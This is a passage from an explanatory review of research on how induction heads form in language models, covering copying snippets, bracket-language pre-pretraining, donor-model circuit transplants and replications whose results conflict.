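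The table compares forward snippets with ordinary text alone. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The benchmarks are 14 widely used few-shot tests, and the function tasks are 19 simple exercises, such as capitalising a word or picking the first item in a list.

| Parameters | Training data | Perplexity | Benchmarks | Function tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | Ordinary text | 21.8 | 22.7% | 5.3% |
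| 0.13B | With forward snippets | 25.8 | 21.9% | 4.1% |
| 0.5B | Ordinary text | 16.0 | 23.6% | 9.6% |
| 0.5B | With forward snippets | 17.9 | 23.9% | 7.8% |
| 1B | Ordinary text | 14.1 | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| 1B | With forward snippets | 14.9 | 23.9% | 15.2% |

Snippets raised perplexity at every size, though by less in larger models. The benchmark scores hardly differed, but all the models scored close to chance on many of the tests, so those tests could not have revealed a difference. On the function tasks, the largest model did clearly better without snippets. It did better even at picking the first of three listed words (69% against 52%), although the answer is in the prompt and the snippets gave practice in copying. Reversed and mixed snippets gave similar results at this size.

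### More heads without better results

The researchers conclude that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction-head activity, but their measurements support this only for the two smaller sizes. In the smallest model, they counted five induction heads with the best snippet version and three with ordinary text. In the middle one, they counted eight and seven, and in the largest, six and 12. They measured heads only at the end of training, so we don't know whether snippets made them form sooner. The paper describes some heads as emerging "earlier", but this means in a lower layer.

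When the researchers switched off the top 2% of heads in each layer, the largest model trained on ordinary text lost 19.5% of its score on function tasks, compared with 4.0% when they switched off random heads instead. The model trained with forward snippets lost 14.5% and 2.6%, respectively. The researchers suggest that snippets produce several heads that can replace one another, so losing some of them matters less.

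The evidence for this is mixed. In the middle-sized model, the difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones was larger with forward snippets (14.1 percentage points) than without snippets (10.4). Redundancy also can't explain the whole difference in performance, because the largest ordinary model still scored about 16.1% after losing its top induction heads, more than the intact model trained with forward snippets.

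One likely reason the copying snippets raise perplexity is that they leave the model less practice on ordinary text. In the smallest model, raising the initial chance of a snippet from 25% to 100% raised perplexity from 23.9 to 31.4. The first half of every snippet is also random, so the model can learn nothing useful from predicting it, and the Pile's frequent repeats already provide plenty of practice at copying. Chen, Luo and Pan's template-based synthetic text, which imitates real documents, strengthened induction heads with no noticeable effect on loss.

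The model may also have learned a positional shortcut from the snippets instead of an induction head. In a forward snippet, the token to copy is always exactly 20 places back, which favours the kind of shortcut that Kawata and colleagues studied. The researchers tested heads on repeated blocks of 500 tokens, where a head that always looks 20 places back would score almost zero, so such heads could have formed without showing up in the results.

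### Why models hardly learned reversed copying

Reversed copying needs an "anti-induction head". In "A B C D E E D", the model must predict C after the second D. A previous-token head has already recorded, at the first D, that the preceding token was C. The anti-induction head attends to the first D and outputs the recorded C, whereas an induction head uses such a record only to decide where to attend.

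In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) proved that finding the token after a given one and finding the token before it are equally expressible in a simplified programming language that predicts which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. Neither direction should therefore be harder for the architecture. Yet Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were consistently better at finding the token after. When the models were trained on the specific tasks, the difference disappeared where the theory predicts that models can handle longer inputs. Veitsman and colleagues suggest that pretraining produces more induction circuits because forward copying is more natural, since names and phrases often recur in their original order and almost never in reverse.

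This doesn't fully explain why reversed snippets failed to produce anti-induction heads. The highest anti-induction score in any of the main Bi-Induct models was about 0.04, in a model trained on forward snippets. The heads may have formed and then faded, since snippets became rare towards the end of training and the heads wouldn't have helped predict ordinary text. The test may also have missed some reversed copying, because it measured attention on 500-token blocks repeated in their original order, whereas the models were trained to reverse 20 tokens.

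### Training on an artificial language first

Another approach, pre-pretraining, trains a model briefly on a small, often synthetic corpus before ordinary pretraining on text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) compared four artificial languages for this first phase. They used a 160-million-parameter model, which they then trained on about 665 million tokens of web text.

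| Language | Rule | Example | Effect on later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | one type of bracket, properly nested | ((())) | lower |
| k-Dyck | several types, properly nested | ([{}]) | lower |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | several types that may cross | ([{])} | lowest |
| ww | a string, then an exact copy | 123123 | no improvement |

Copying was the only one of the four languages that didn't help, however long the first phase lasted. Hu and colleagues point out that it has no hierarchical structure and that transformers have trouble extending it to longer strings. If symbols recur within the string, an ordinary induction head can't determine which earlier occurrence to continue from. If the strings have a fixed length, the second copy also starts in a predictable place, so the model could again use a positional shortcut. Hu and colleagues examined attention heads only for k-Shuffle Dyck, so we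 don't know what the model learned from the copying language.

Training on k-Shuffle Dyck brackets worked best at 500 steps, and longer training reduced the benefit. With this short phase, a model with a billion parameters reached the ordinary model's final loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, instead of 1.63 billion. That is 33% fewer tokens, but the result comes from a single run.

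The model reused some of the attention heads from the bracket phase for English. Hu and colleagues found the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets, then kept only those heads after the model had learned English. The model did better than when they kept a random half. The experiment doesn't show what these heads do.

### Donors that already have induction heads

*What Survives the Reset* identifies the circuit behind one such benefit. The researchers call a model from the first phase a donor because its weights become the starting point for the next phase. They trained donors on English, German, Turkish, k-Shuffle Dyck, or English text in which a part-of-speech tag (noun, verb and so on) replaced every word. Each donor's training data contained between 1 million and 100 million words. The models had 127 million parameters and 144 attention heads.

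Before the second phase, which always used English, the researchers replaced the tokenizer and reset the token vectors and the output layer. This removed everything tied to particular words. The table shows how much lower perplexity was at each point with the best donor of each type than with no donor.

| Donor's training data | After 10M words of English | After 30M | After 100M | After 300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
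| English | 45% | 21% | 3% | 1% |
| German | 35% | 14% | 2% | not tested |
| Turkish | 37% | 13% | 0% | not tested |
| Part-of-speech tags | 20% | 13% | 2% | not tested |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 11% | 8% | 4% | 3% |

German and Turkish donors gave most of the benefit of an English one, so most of that benefit didn't come from knowing English. Models that started from English or part-of-speech donors formed induction heads much sooner than models without a donor. Within a single run of 100 million words, their advantage peaked while only they had induction heads. It then shrank quickly between about 15 and 30 million words, as the model without a donor formed its own. By 300 million words, the advantage of the main English donor was too small to distinguish from random variation.

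The head start may last longer, measured in tokens, when training uses larger batches. Induction heads should emerge in these models after about 39 million tokens, or 27 million words, according to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, and this is within the observed range. They should emerge far later with Pythia's much larger batches, but nobody has tested whether the benefit of a donor lasts correspondingly longer.

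The induction heads also stayed in the same positions. Three models that started from the same English donor had three induction heads in common, all inherited from the donor. Three ordinary models that started from the same random weights, but with different token vectors, data order and tokenizers, had none in common.

### Transplanting and building the circuit

These observations don't prove that the circuit caused the benefit, because a donor's weights could just be easier to train. The researchers therefore moved parts of the English donor into an otherwise random model, which they call grafting. They also did the reverse, called re-drawing, by replacing the same parts of the donor with new random weights. After 30 million words of training, they compared the models on a scale where the ordinary model is 0% and the complete donor is 100%.

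| Parts of the donor | Benefit when grafted | Benefit left after re-drawing |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and these six heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| Six random heads | −12% | 97% |

The circuit's heads and the first layer each provided little of the benefit alone, but together they provided most of it. Random heads from the same layers were much less effective. The re-drawing results are less specific to induction, because replacing the first layer alone removed 70% of the benefit, and that layer may also help in ways unrelated to induction.

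The previous-token heads need the first layer because its feed-forward part adds nearly the same vector at every position. Removing this output cut the strongest previous-token head's attention to the preceding token from 0.99 to 0.03, but the head worked normally when the researchers replaced the output with its average.

A constant vector is useful because of how the model represents position. It uses rotary embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in the vectors that a head compares, by an angle that grows with position. Each pair rotates at its own speed. If the vectors are otherwise the same everywhere, the raw attention score depends only on the distance d between two tokens:

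score(d) = Σ A_p cos(θ_p d − φ_p)

A_p is the strength of pair p, θ_p is how far it rotates per position, and φ_p is a shift that the head's weights determine. Setting φ_p equal to θ_p makes every term largest at d = 1, the preceding token. The fastest pair rotates by one radian per position, so with a strength of 1 it contributes 1 at distance 1, 0.54 at distance 2 and −0.42 at distance 3. That pair peaks again about six positions further back, but adding fast pairs with different speeds prevents a second peak of the same height in the total score. The slowest pairs hardly rotate over short distances, so they can subtract a similar amount everywhere, leaving only the preceding token with a positive score.

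The researchers used this to write a complete induction circuit by hand. Three heads in the first layer copy the current token, the feed-forward part adds the constant vector, and two previous-token heads use that vector to attend one place back. Four induction heads then compare tokens using only the slow pairs, so distance hardly affects the match. Before training, the induction heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81.

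After 30 million words, perplexity was 88.4 in the ordinary model, 70.9 with the full donor and 70.5 with the hand-built circuit, which therefore gave 102% of the donor's benefit. The researchers designed the circuit using measurements of the English donor's heads, but it contained none of the donor's weights and no knowledge of English. This is strong evidence that an induction circuit by itself can lower the loss early in training. The researchers tested the hand-built circuit only at 30 million words and didn't measure few-shot learning, so the experiment doesn't show a lasting improvement in ability.

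### Why brackets help without an induction circuit

The k-Shuffle Dyck donor formed no induction heads, and models that started from it formed them no earlier than ordinary models. This is because the researchers' bracket generator has an even chance of opening a bracket at each step, so what followed an earlier "(" is a poor guide to what will follow the next one. Copying is therefore unreliable, and Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads don't form when repetition reliability is too low.

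The bracket donor's benefit also came at a different time. In the single long run, it peaked at about 15% after 4 to 5 million words, before any of the models had induction heads, and about 5% remained at 100 million words. Models must therefore learn something else from brackets. To predict which brackets can close, a model has to track all those still open, perhaps over a long distance, which may also help with text. The bracket donor also passed on one previous-token head, which could help a model predict from the last two tokens. The researchers did not test either explanation.

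At 300 million words, the bracket donor with 100 million words of training had lower perplexity than the corresponding English donor in all three runs. Bracket donors with less training had no clear advantage over the ordinary model at that point, so only one of the five amounts of donor training showed a clear lasting benefit.

Donors trained on only 1 million words of English, German or Turkish lowered perplexity after 1 million words of the second phase, but raised it by 24% to 51% after 10 and 30 million words, and by 6% to 13% after 100 million. The researchers have no explanation. The learning rate may have contributed, since the best rate for training on 1 million words of English was four times the best rate for 100 million. Large updates over a very short run could leave the weights in a poor state for further training, but this is untested.

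### Replications with conflicting results

In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the bracket experiment in six languages, with three random seeds for each setting. For their smallest English models, seven of eight settings improved in all three runs. In the other five languages, only 13 of 40 did. Another 21 improved in some runs and got worse in others, and six got worse in all three. The tokenizer also affected the results. A single successful run, like the one behind the 33% saving, is therefore weak evidence that the method will work elsewhere.

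Some of the reported benefit may come from the ordinary model being poorly initialized. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced a 5.4% reduction in perplexity from training on neural cellular automata, which are grids of symbols that change according to a fixed rule. They then reduced the standard deviation of the initial token vectors from 1 to 0.02. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the synthetic phase no longer made a difference.

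Stern and colleagues also tested synthetic training as an addition to text training and as a replacement for some of it. When they added it without reducing the amount of text, it lowered the loss at 50 and 100 million tokens of text, even compared with the best ordinary model. With the best initialization, the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens. When synthetic training replaced text training that used the same amount of compute, it never gave a lower loss. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, repeating the text worked better. The same was true of a synthetic corpus that trains models to look up the value of a name declared earlier, which is close to what an induction head does.

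Models also forgot much of what they learned in the first phase. Their loss on the synthetic data began to rise as soon as text training started. Spreading the same data evenly through training prevented this, but did not clearly lower the loss on text. A model that has forgotten how to predict brackets may still have useful circuits. In *What Survives the Reset*, the induction heads remained, but their benefit shrank because the ordinary model had caught up.

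Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found longer-lasting benefits. They trained models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and measured average scores on ten benchmarks. At 3 billion parameters, a model that started with k-Shuffle Dyck scored 62.3% after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model scored 62.0% after 84 billion. The average advantage at 7 billion parameters was only 0.6 points, but it was positive at every checkpoint they compared. A control phase of ordinary text had little effect, so the extra training steps don't explain the gain.

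These results don't directly contradict those of Stern and colleagues, because a benchmark score can improve without a measurable change in loss. But the researchers ran most settings only once and did not vary the initialization, which mattered a lot in the other study.

Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the gains to better retrieval from earlier text. In all 12 combinations of text and model size in their main experiment, brackets improved the models' ability to repeat a list of nouns, but had an inconsistent effect on judging grammar. The gains are unlikely to come from induction heads forming earlier. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that the heads emerge after about 0.7 billion tokens for these batch and context sizes, and these measurements come from much later. Brackets could have made the heads stronger, but the researchers did not measure them. k-Shuffle Dyck also may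 not require a model to retrieve a particular bracket, since the model can work out which types can close by counting how many of each are open.

### Several tasks at once

More varied training data can also shorten the time before a model starts using its context. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences of input-output pairs from an unknown function. Each model had to work out the function from the earlier pairs and apply it to the next input. The researchers trained each model on either a single family of functions or a mix of up to six.

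| Task | Steps to leave the plateau, alone | With five other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 35,600 | 1,900 |
| Quadratic regression | 17,100 | 2,400 |
| Parity of two hidden bits | more than 1,000,000 | 2,300 |
| Parity of three hidden bits | more than 1,000,000 | 3,200 |

The total batch size stayed the same, so with six tasks each one received a sixth of the examples. The model therefore needed about 110 times fewer linear regression examples than when it trained on that task alone. During the plateau, the model already gave the best answer possible without using the earlier pairs, so the remaining step was learning to use them. Kim and colleagues propose that the tasks share some structure and that a mixture helps the model learn it sooner. This resembles Reddy's finding that an easier partial solution can help the full circuit form later.

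Faster learning does not show that induction heads formed sooner. In linear regression, for example, the right output is usually a new number, so copying an earlier output won't produce it. When Kim and colleagues added a task based on sequences from random automata (machines that move between states and emit symbols), the other tasks became faster to learn, but the automaton task did not.
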